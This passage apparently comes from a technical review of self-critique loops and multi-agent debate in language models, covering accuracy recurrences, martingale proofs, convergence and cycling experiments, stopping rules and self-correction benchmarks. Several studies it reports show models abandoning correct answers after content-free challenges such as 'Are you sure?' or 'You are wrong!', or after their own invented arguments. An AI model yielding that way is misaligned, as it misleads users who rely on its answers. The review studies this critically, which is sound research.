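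If the critic objects twice as often, to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the ceiling is still 0.75, but the loop reaches it faster. Only a better ratio of justified to unjustified objections raises the ceiling. If the critic must object to everything, the keep rate and the repair rate both become 0.5, and one round takes any model to 50% accuracy. On a yes/no question where every objection flips the answer, the keep rate is 0 and the repair rate is 1, so a model that starts at 0.85 accuracy alternates between 0.85 and 0.15 forever.

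Even a few invented objections can make a strong model less accurate. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly and its review repairs half of its errors. It has 49 right answers for every wrong one, so the review improves accuracy only if the model keeps more than about 99% of its right answers.

If an outside check recognises and protects every right answer, the keep rate is 1 and the ceiling is 100% for any positive repair rate. With a repair rate of 0.15, a model that starts at 0.60 reaches 0.92 after ten rounds. In effect, the model guesses until a reliable check confirms its answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback. The recurrence alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it implies only that the ceiling is below 100% whenever the keep rate is below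 1. A model with a keep rate of 0.999 and a repair rate of 0.2 would have a ceiling of 99.5%. How low the ceiling is depends on the model and the prompt.

### How well the recurrence fits

To test the recurrence, Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from a single round, predicted accuracy in later rounds and compared the predictions with results from five rounds of review. They used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely, and accuracy approached the ceiling without passing it.

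Because of the cost, the test covered only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, including all eight datasets for one model and all eight models on one dataset of yes/no questions. Five rounds may be too few to show a slow departure from the predicted curve. The standard prompt also just asked the question again, without requesting written criticism, so the good fit is evidence about repeated answering and only indirectly about self-critique.

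The prompt matters a great deal. When the researchers used "Are you sure?" with Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from round to round towards a lower ceiling. They attribute this kind of failure to prompts that upset the balance between keeping correct answers and repairing wrong ones. The wording implies that something is wrong, so it probably encourages the model to invent objections. They suggest trying several prompts on questions with known answers and choosing the one with the highest ceiling.

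The recurrence also assumes that the rates stay constant. For a single question, this is plausible if the model sees only its latest answer, as in these experiments, but less so if it also sees every earlier draft and criticism, as in the loop used by Madaan and colleagues. Across a whole dataset, the assumption can fail even if each question's own rates never change, because questions differ in difficulty.

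The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Yang and colleagues. A model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. In each round, review has a 50% chance of repairing each of 20 wrong answers, but it never repairs the other 20. It also never makes a right answer wrong. The first round repairs 10 of the 40 wrong answers on average, so the measured repair rate is 0.25 and the keep rate is 1. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach 100%, but it actually approaches 80% because 20 answers are never repaired.

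| Round | Right answers on average | Repair rate in the next round | Prediction from the first-round rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25% | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 17% | 70 |
| 2 | 75 | 10% | 77.5 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 6% | 83.1 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 3% | 87.3 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 2% | 90.5 |
| limit | 80 | 0% | 100 |

The repair rate falls because the critic fixes the easy errors first, so the ones it can't fix make up a growing share of the rest. Similarly, if the critic overturns fragile right answers first, the keep rate rises, which biases the prediction downward. After two rounds the prediction is only 2.5 points too high, so a short test might not reveal the problem.

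Yang and colleagues report some evidence against a difference this extreme. For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. They also gave that model first answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and it always converged to the same final accuracy. In the invented example, a run that started with every answer right would stay at 100%, so the final accuracy would depend on the initial accuracy. However, this second test would not detect smaller differences between questions. If the model can both spoil a right answer to a question and fix a wrong one, its long-run accuracy on that question doesn't depend on its first answer, but the ceiling computed from the first round could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues checked that the rates were constant for only one model, and a harder dataset with more errors beyond the model's knowledge might look more like the invented example.

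### Debate among copies

A common alternative to a single critic is a debate in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (*Debate or Vote*, 2025) prove that under a symmetry condition, such a debate does not change the average belief in the right answer.

In Choi and colleagues' model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy it saw give that answer, including itself. In the simplest case, which they describe as iterative self-refinement, a copy sees only its own last answer.

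Suppose this lone copy has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. With probability 0.6 it gives the right answer, and its belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it gives the wrong one, and its belief falls to 3/6. Its expected belief after answering is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*.

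To prove this in general, suppose a copy has total weight S, assigns probability p to the right answer, and sees n answers. Its weight on the right answer is pS. If the copies it observes also assign the right answer probability p on average, the expected number of right answers it sees is np. Its expected new belief is then (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p.

Under the symmetry condition, a copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it observes. This holds when identical copies all see each other, when every copy sees only itself, and when separate groups of identical copies don't interact. It can fail when copies see only some of the others. Suppose three identical copies are in a line and each sees itself and its neighbors. Each starts with weight 1 on the right answer out of a total of 2. If only the first copy answers correctly, their beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle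 copy's belief is then 0.40, but the average belief of the copies it observes is about 0.38, so the condition fails for the next round.

A martingale between 0 and 1 always converges, so the theorem describes a loop that converges without getting closer to the truth on average. The lone copy with weights 3 and 2 follows a Pólya urn process, and by a standard result its final belief is below one half in about 31% of runs. The copy started out favouring the right answer and received no new information, but in those runs it came to favour the wrong one only because its early answers happened to be wrong and it counted them as evidence.

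The theorem also fits the accuracy recurrence. In its first round, the lone copy has a keep rate of 4/6 and a repair rate of 3/6. These rates give an accuracy ceiling of exactly 0.6, which the copy has already reached.

Voting works differently. If five copies answer a yes/no question independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68. Choi and colleagues prove that if each copy is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, the probability that the most common answer is right approaches 1 as the number of independent copies grows. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

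Their experiments used five copies of small Qwen and Llama models on seven benchmarks. Voting on the first answers averaged 77% for Qwen and 72% for Llama, while no form of debate averaged more than 74% for Qwen or 70% for Llama. The comparison depended on how answers were extracted. On school mathematics problems, voting beat debate by 94% to 89% when copies had to state their final answer in a fixed format. With an earlier paper's extraction method, debate appeared to win by 75% to 67%.

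They describe the average accuracy of the individual copies as essentially flat across rounds, as a martingale predicts, but this is true of only some benchmarks. Over five rounds, Qwen's accuracy barely moved on common-sense and medical questions, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on school mathematics. Falls of this size look more like the result of invented objections than of critique that neither helps nor harms on average.

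The theorem proves that repetition and peer influence alone don't help on average. Its main weakness is that the copies in this model count answers without assessing the reasons behind them. The proof no longer applies if a copy can tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Critique that favours the truth

Choi and colleagues removed the neutrality by locking in any copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68% instead of 50%. The method needs an answer key, so the result shows only how much a perfect keep rate would help. Two practical substitutes, which steer copies towards the previous round's majority, were more accurate than ordinary debate but slightly less accurate than simple voting on average.

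*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing assessment to the model. In each round, a copy also privately critiques what it has read and distributes a fixed amount of extra weight among the answers accordingly. The copy's expected belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the copy's current belief in it, and falls if the share is smaller.

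Take the lone copy with weights 3 and 2 again, and suppose that its critique adds one unit of weight per round, with 0.8 of it on the right answer. The expected belief after one round is (3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/7, or about 0.63. If the critique stays this good, the expected belief reaches about 0.71 after ten rounds and approaches 0.8 from below. If the critique put only 0.4 on the right answer, the expected belief would fall towards 0.4. As in the recurrence, the quality of the critique sets the limit, and more rounds only bring the expected belief closer to it.

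Progress is slow because weight from earlier rounds accumulates, so each new critique counts for less. Liu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the critique keeps a fixed advantage over the current belief. Such an advantage cannot last forever, since belief cannot exceed 1. The copies' answers also become more alike as they read each other, which makes voting at the end less useful. By the paper's formula, five copies whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent copies. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two effects explain why debates often peak early and then get worse.

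In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each copy state how sure it is, and the others give more weight to confident answers. They prove that if confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer drifts upward. If every right answer counts double, for example, the lone copy's expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.63 in one round. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, there would be no such drift. Because language models are often confident when wrong, the researchers trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use it. They acknowledge that poor confidence estimates could reduce the benefit.

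They also address the errors that critique cannot fix because the right answer never comes up. Five ordinary samples from their Qwen model contained only 1.45 different answers on average, so the copies had little to disagree about. When they chose a more varied five from ten candidates, the share of questions with at least one right answer in the set rose from 79% to 91%. This selection does not help the copies recognise the right answer when it is present.

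Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the martingale theorem beside an apparently opposite result by Hu and colleagues (2025). In Hu and colleagues' model, a hidden concept determines the responses, and copies update their beliefs about the concept according to how well it explains the responses they read. If at least one response fits the true concept better than any rival, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that response. The two theorems are compatible because they assume that copies read differently. In the martingale model, a correct answer counts as one vote among several, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model its content can give it extra weight.

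Yoa and colleagues therefore start a debate only when a leading copy is unsure of its answer. They prove that accuracy improves by at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often another copy then supplies a correct response, and how much such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. The proof assumes that a debate without a correct response does no harm on average, which leaves out much of the damage from invented objections. The method also can't help on questions where the leader is confidently wrong, because no debate takes place.

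## Experiments on whether loops stop, cycle or drift

Most evaluations of self-critique score only the final answer. Researchers need every draft to tell whether a loop has settled, and several recent studies record them. When the prompt allows a model to leave a good draft alone, changes usually become small within a few rounds. When the prompt requires a change every round, the loop may alternate between two versions or drift away from its starting point. A draft that has stopped changing can still be wrong, and some models keep returning the same faulty text even after receiving a program's exact description of the error.

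### When the model may leave a draft alone

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 ICML machine learning conference ten times each. They ran the loop once at the default temperature and again at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in the model's word choice. They also had it revise 15 abstracts from 2020 at temperature 0. Every abstract settled by their approximate test, and at least one round left many of them unchanged.

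| Abstracts and setting | Had an unchanged round | Average first unchanged round | Unchanged in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default temperature | 47 of 50 | 4.7 | 28 of 50 |
| 2025, temperature 0 | 50 of 50 | 2.6 | 46 of 50 |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 15 of 15 | 3.0 | 12 of 15 |

Some abstracts changed again after a round that had left them unchanged. At the default temperature, 19 did so in round ten. At temperature 0, four of the 2025 abstracts did so too, although a text that comes back unchanged once should stay the same in every later round. This is probably because the same request doesn't always produce the same reply, even at temperature 0.

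At the default temperature, the average edit shrank towards about 0.7% of the text per round. The excess over 0.7% fell by about 60% each round.

The conditions favoured convergence. The researchers turned off explicit reasoning, and their prompt told the model to leave already optimal sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. To check quality, they had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 run. It chose the tenth revision every time. This is some evidence that the editing improved the style, but we can infer little from it about loops in which the conclusion itself is in doubt.

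In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 sequences of ten rounds on three small models from 2024. The tasks covered arithmetic and code, which have right and wrong answers, as well as explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model only criticised and revised its own previous output. In these, the average change per round fell from 19% of the text in the first two rounds to 9% in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly, so the smaller edits didn't mean the models were getting closer to correct answers.

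Individual models differed widely from these averages. By rounds six and seven, Claude 3 Haiku was changing about 2% of its text per round, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was still changing 17%. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without an outside check met DeVilling's own test for a plateau, defined as an average change below 5% over three rounds.

In the other half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a fact. The change per round then rose from 15% in round two to 19% in round four. DeVilling takes this as evidence that self-critique needs contact with something outside the model. That may well be true, but a model would probably edit more after receiving any new information, and the size of an edit does not show whether it corrected anything. The prompt for the other rounds also told the models not to add new information, which made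 small edits more likely.

### When every round demands a change

A model told to paraphrase has to change the wording every round, so its output can't settle on a single text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, feeding each output back in. Most sentences have a huge number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon alternated between two similar groups of them. In one run, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then again that it "serves as a safeguard".

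To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-4o averaged 0.81 and Llama-3-70B, which had one of the weaker cycles, averaged 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so this score alone isn't enough to identify a cycle. However, versions from odd-numbered rounds resembled each other more than they resembled versions from even-numbered rounds, as they would in a two-step cycle.

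Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle partly to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, so the model can always return to A. They found similar behaviour when models translated text into another language and back, and when they polished it. Switching at random among four prompts, or alternating among four models, did not break the cycle.

The polishing result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that polished abstracts mostly settled. The two studies used different models and prompts. Permission to leave good sentences alone probably explains some of the difference, but neither study varied that instruction by itself. A critic that must find a flaw every round, like the one whose objections kept reversing the verdict on 91, may make a self-critique loop behave like the paraphrasing models.

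A demand for change doesn't always produce a cycle. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model one sentence about music and ran two prompts for 50 rounds each. Under one prompt, the model had to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping the meaning. Under the other, it had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

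Under the rewriting prompt, consecutive versions stayed close in meaning, with similarity mostly between 0.82 and 0.95. Under the negation prompt, similarity fluctuated between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the text soon had almost nothing to do with the original sentence. The model lost detail with each summary and never returned to the original claim, although negating a claim twice should restore it. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, more than the model, determines how a loop behaves. The experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it shows that a prompt can make this difference, but not how often it does.

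### Stable drafts that the checker rejects

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which the criticism was always correct and complete. The researchers gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as using an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every rule the draft still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

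The researchers then classified the 12,170 runs that failed.

| How the failed run ended | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three drafts identical | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Repeating cycle of two to four drafts | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Other repetition | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| No repetition | 15% | 21% | 10% |
| Number of failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

In more than half of the failures, the model ended by returning the same text three times in a row, although it had received an accurate list of the errors each time. A rule that stops when the text stops changing would have counted all of these runs as converged. The table doesn't show what share of all stable drafts are wrong, because each run ended as soon as it succeeded, so a correct draft could not repeat.

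Single-revision tests on the length task suggest that models can get stuck by failing to act on correct criticism. When asked for anything from ten words fewer to twenty words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged. A better critic can give the model more accurate criticism but doesn't help the model act on it.

Some models benefited from later rounds. On exact-length tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash had solved 41% of cases after four revisions and 70% after eight. But among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, runs with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the remaining error and other differences. When they extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

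Earlier drafts in the conversation may help keep a model stuck. Jiang and colleagues took 203 length tasks on which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself, and deleted the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and its error report. The chance that the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose much less, by 11 points to 22% for Llama and by 5 points to 8% for GLM. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. It is therefore unclear whether keeping a full record of past mistakes, as Madaan and colleagues do, helps or hinders a model in escaping a repeated error.

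Debates among several agents can also become repetitive, though the evidence is weaker. In *Decoupling Thought from Speech*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) ran 270 debates in which three agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, defended rival policies in a simulated crisis while sudden developments interrupted them. To stop agents from repeating arguments and drifting from their assigned roles, the full version of the system had each agent privately anticipate its opponents' arguments and look up its own principles before speaking. The average score from a judge model rose from 0.694 to 0.822. Private planning without the lookup made no significant difference.

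The judge is the main weakness. On 200 arguments with human ratings, its scores correlated only weakly with those ratings (r = 0.376), and its average error of 0.188 was larger than the improvement. Averaging over 90 debates per version removes much of the random error but would not remove a bias towards a certain style. The judge also scored qualities such as clarity and relevance, which a false argument can also have.

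### Answers that flip

Other studies track only the answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" They counted how often the models dropped a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost, corrected | "You are wrong!": lost, corrected |
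|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2, 7 | 14, 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72, 6 | 30, 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9, 10 | 93, 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6, 12 | 14, 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers when told that it was wrong, although neither message contains any information about the question. Each model was vulnerable to a different message, which suggests that they respond to the wording of a challenge as well as to any doubt about the answer. Each run included only one challenge, so the experiment can't distinguish a lasting change from the first half of a cycle.

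In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. They challenged each correct answer over eight rounds, using a different message each round, in random order. The messages included "Are you sure?", an appeal to majority opinion and a suggested wrong answer. GPT-5.1 kept 94% of its correct answers through all eight rounds. Claude 4.5 kept only 48%, and it switched between right and wrong at least three times on 21% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

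For all nine models, the most common kind of flip lasted at least two rounds before the model returned to the right answer. A test that compares only two consecutive answers could therefore accept a wrong answer during such a flip. But the changing messages may have caused much of the switching, so these rates don't show how often a model would switch answers in response to its own criticism.

Results for one model can also differ widely between experiments. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its correct answers throughout Li and colleagues' eight rounds, but abandoned more than half of its correct answers after a single follow-up question in Saadat and Nemzer's experiment. The two experiments used different test questions and settings, so a flip rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

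A third experiment is closer to self-critique because the challenge is an argument. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the question in a fresh session, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23% and Llama-3.1-8B 97%. The length of the argument made little difference on average.

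When the researchers told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, every model flipped more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 64% to 83%. In a self-critique loop, it is similarly obvious to the model that the criticism is its own. Using a different model as critic may not help much. In tests with arguments from other models, 77% of the variation in flip rates depended on which model was reading the argument and only 12% on which had written it.

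Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off explicit reasoning, and their prompt introduced each argument as supporting "another choice as correct", which is itself a hint to switch. They tested only correct answers, so the rates don't show whether the same models would accept a good argument against a wrong answer. A model that changes its answer 97% of the time would probably change back if it then read an argument for its first answer, but they stopped after one argument.

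Answers can flip even within a single attempt. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to commit to an answer at successive points in their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, there were about three flips per attempt that reversed within a few steps. Stopping the reasoning during one of these flips would produce an answer that the model was about to drop.

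### Why the contraction theorem does not apply

Edits that shrink every round suggest, but don't prove, that the loop is a contraction, the property that guaranteed a single limit for argument strengths. In an earlier version of the project reported in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) claimed that a loop between a writer and a critic is a contraction, but later withdrew the claim. Nobody has proved the necessary bound for a language model, and identical calls can give different results.

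The requirement is also much stronger than anything these experiments measured. A contraction must bring *any* two drafts closer together, while the experiments compare successive drafts from one run. Suppose the distance between two drafts is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Two drafts one edit apart would then have to produce revisions less than one edit apart, so the revisions would be identical. Since a chain of single edits connects any two drafts, every draft would produce the same revision. The loop would reach its final text in one round, whatever the first draft contained.

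Other distances avoid this result. Shrivastava and Tacheny both compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But as Tacheny points out, nobody can verify that a model call meets the conditions of the classical theorems. Two drafts that differ by one "not" may have nearly the same embedding and lead to very different revisions. A loop that alternates between two versions, as the paraphrasing models roughly did, cannot be a contraction, because the distance between the two versions stays the same.

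A weaker guarantee holds if the model is fully deterministic, sees only its latest draft and has a maximum output length. The number of possible drafts is then finite, so some draft must eventually recur, and the loop repeats forever from there. It may repeat one draft or a cycle of any length, and the first repeat could take an astronomical number of rounds. Random sampling removes this guarantee. Shrivastava proves only that his own loop ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

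### What stopping rules can detect

Shrivastava tested stopping rules on 60 questions that require facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B served as both writer and critic for six rounds, and each rule was then applied to the same recorded runs to determine where it would have stopped them. The distance between successive drafts fell on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs. One small change is therefore weak evidence that a loop has settled, so the similarity rule required two in a row.

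| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens used | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run six rounds | 6.0 | none | 0.670 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | none | 0.670 |
| Stop after two small changes in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |

The similarity rule saved more than a third of the tokens, the units of text that models process, with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. The first draft scored highest, although its lead over the sixth could be chance (p = 0.17). The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round, whereas the critic that Madaan and colleagues studied approved answers to mathematics problems readily. The questions had short answers that often needed no revision, so iteration might do better on longer tasks.

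A rule that compares each draft only with the one before also misreads several kinds of run:

| What the loop does | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Alternates between two very different drafts | Runs to the maximum without identifying the cycle |
| Alternates between two similar drafts with opposite answers | Stops and reports convergence |
| Drifts slowly in one direction | Stops and reports convergence |
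| Pauses, then moves somewhere else | Stops during the pause |
| Repeats a wrong draft | Stops and reports convergence |

Comparing each draft with several older ones would expose the first kind of run and, given enough rounds, the third. Comparing the answers separately would expose the second. The fourth is harder to detect. In Tacheny's rewriting run, one way of grouping the drafts gave two stable phases, one up to round 18 and one from round 21 to the end, and no rule could have predicted at round 18 that the text would soon leave the first phase. A stricter threshold divided the same run into five phases and a looser one gave a single phase, so whether the loop had settled depended partly on the threshold.

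Comparing drafts can't show that a loop has settled on a wrong answer, because wrong answers can stay the same from round to round just as correct ones can. Stability is evidence that further rounds under the same prompt would probably change little, so stopping there can save money, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

Shrivastava also calculated the average score of a perfect rule, which would use hindsight to pick the round with the highest quality score for each question. The result was 0.785, well above every practical rule. Some of that gain is probably not real, because the judge's scores were noisy and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high. The rest would come from recognising the best draft, which may appear several rounds before the loop settles.

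## Experiments on whether self-review corrects errors or entrenches them

Researchers test whether self-review improves a model's answers by grading them before and after review and counting how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The first careful experiments found that models lost accuracy when they reviewed their reasoning without an outside check. Later experiments found large gains on planning problems but very small ones on essays and other open-ended tasks, even with much stronger models. The results depend heavily on how easily a model can check its answer and on whether the method that self-review is compared with gets as much computing. They may also depend on whether the model treats the text as its own.

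### Review with and without an answer key

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran some of those experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

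The first experiment stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key, as the earlier work had done. The second removed the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Review with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
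| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

With the key, accuracy always rose. Without it, every model in the table ended below its starting point.

The answer key inflates the result because it prevents the model from changing a right answer, which sets the keep rate to 1. Even random guessing would then look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked a random untried option each time its answer was marked wrong would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half within two. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers with the key. GPT-4 would reach 91%, above the 85.5%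 it actually reached.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 75% of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that wrong options on the common-sense questions often seemed relevant, and that the request for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

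The wording of the review prompt mattered, but no tested wording raised scores. Llama 2 scored 43.5% on mathematics after a prompt to report any serious problems, and 58.0% after a prompt to verify the answer and explain. Both scores are below the 62.0% it got with no review.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the evidence from Madaan and colleagues' *Self-Refine*. On a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. In a rerun with the original prompts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came from the fuller instructions in the feedback prompt.

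### Repaired and spoiled answers

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduces the CorrectBench benchmark. They applied a range of correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and found that most methods raised average accuracy. The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Madaan and colleagues' method raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%.

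That starting score is suspicious because it is lower than random guessing would get, which is about 25% on GPQA since its questions normally offer four options. A model that does worse than guessing is probably losing marks for some reason other than not knowing the answers, such as giving them in a form the marking scheme doesn't accept, and any second pass might fix that. On school mathematics, the same method raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but prompting the model to reason step by step gave 92.0%.

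CorrectBench also counts both the wrong answers a model fixes and the right answers it spoils. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions that would expose errors in a draft, answers them, and revises. It fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. Tie and colleagues take this as evidence that self-correction works with few misjudgments, but the net effect also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. The table adds the accuracy ceiling these rates imply, calculated with the recurrence from the section on fallible critics.

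| Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Implied ceiling | Claude's accuracy before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 31.6% | 8.1% | 80% | 32.3% |
| AQUA (algebra) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 82% | 81.3% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 52.1% | 6.7% | 89% | 88.3% |

Claude's scores on AQUA and HotpotQA were already nearly perfect. At these rates, one round of review would repair between a third and a half of the errors on each but add only about 0.2 percentage points to the score. The gain would be large only on GPQA, where the starting score is doubtful. This calculation is rough because the answers under review seem to have come from several models, and the rates might be different for Claude's own answers.

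When Claude used a search tool to look up evidence, it corrected more wrong answers (47.1%) and changed fewer right ones to wrong (4.5%), as one would expect from an outside check.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models and found that the stronger ones repaired a smaller share of their errors. Each model attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then reviewed only its wrong solutions.

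| Model | Wrong at first | Recognised as wrong | Repaired | 95% interval for share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 (17%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 (27%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 (29%) | 22–37% |

Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading a problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips that a second look can catch. This is plausible, and selection alone would also produce this pattern, since a strong model's remaining errors are the ones left after it has solved the easier problems. But the intervals overlap widely, and the models themselves classified the errors. The pattern would need more than 30 errors from the strong model to be convincing.

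Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 wrong solutions, although it recognised only 15 as wrong when asked directly. It probably repaired many of them by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake. When Li gave each model its own guess about where the error was, repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude, but rose from 5 to 8 for DeepSeek. A model may repair fewer solutions with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

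Li tested only wrong solutions, so the study can't show whether review would have raised overall accuracy. DeepSeek had 470 right solutions, and if review had made six of them wrong, its accuracy would have fallen despite its five repairs. The same problem affects the paper's most impressive figure, that GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors over up to three rounds, because the test included no right answers that the model could have made wrong.

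### Checking against stated rules

The strongest evidence for self-critique comes from planning. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on problems such as Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only when the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

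The critique prompt included these rules and had the model go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state of the blocks. If it judged the plan wrong, it wrote a new one with access to all the failed plans and critiques. The loop ended when the model approved a plan or after ten rounds. A separate program then graded the final plan. In a comparison condition, that program also replaced the model as critic during the loop.

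| Planning task | First plan | After self-critique | With the program as critic |
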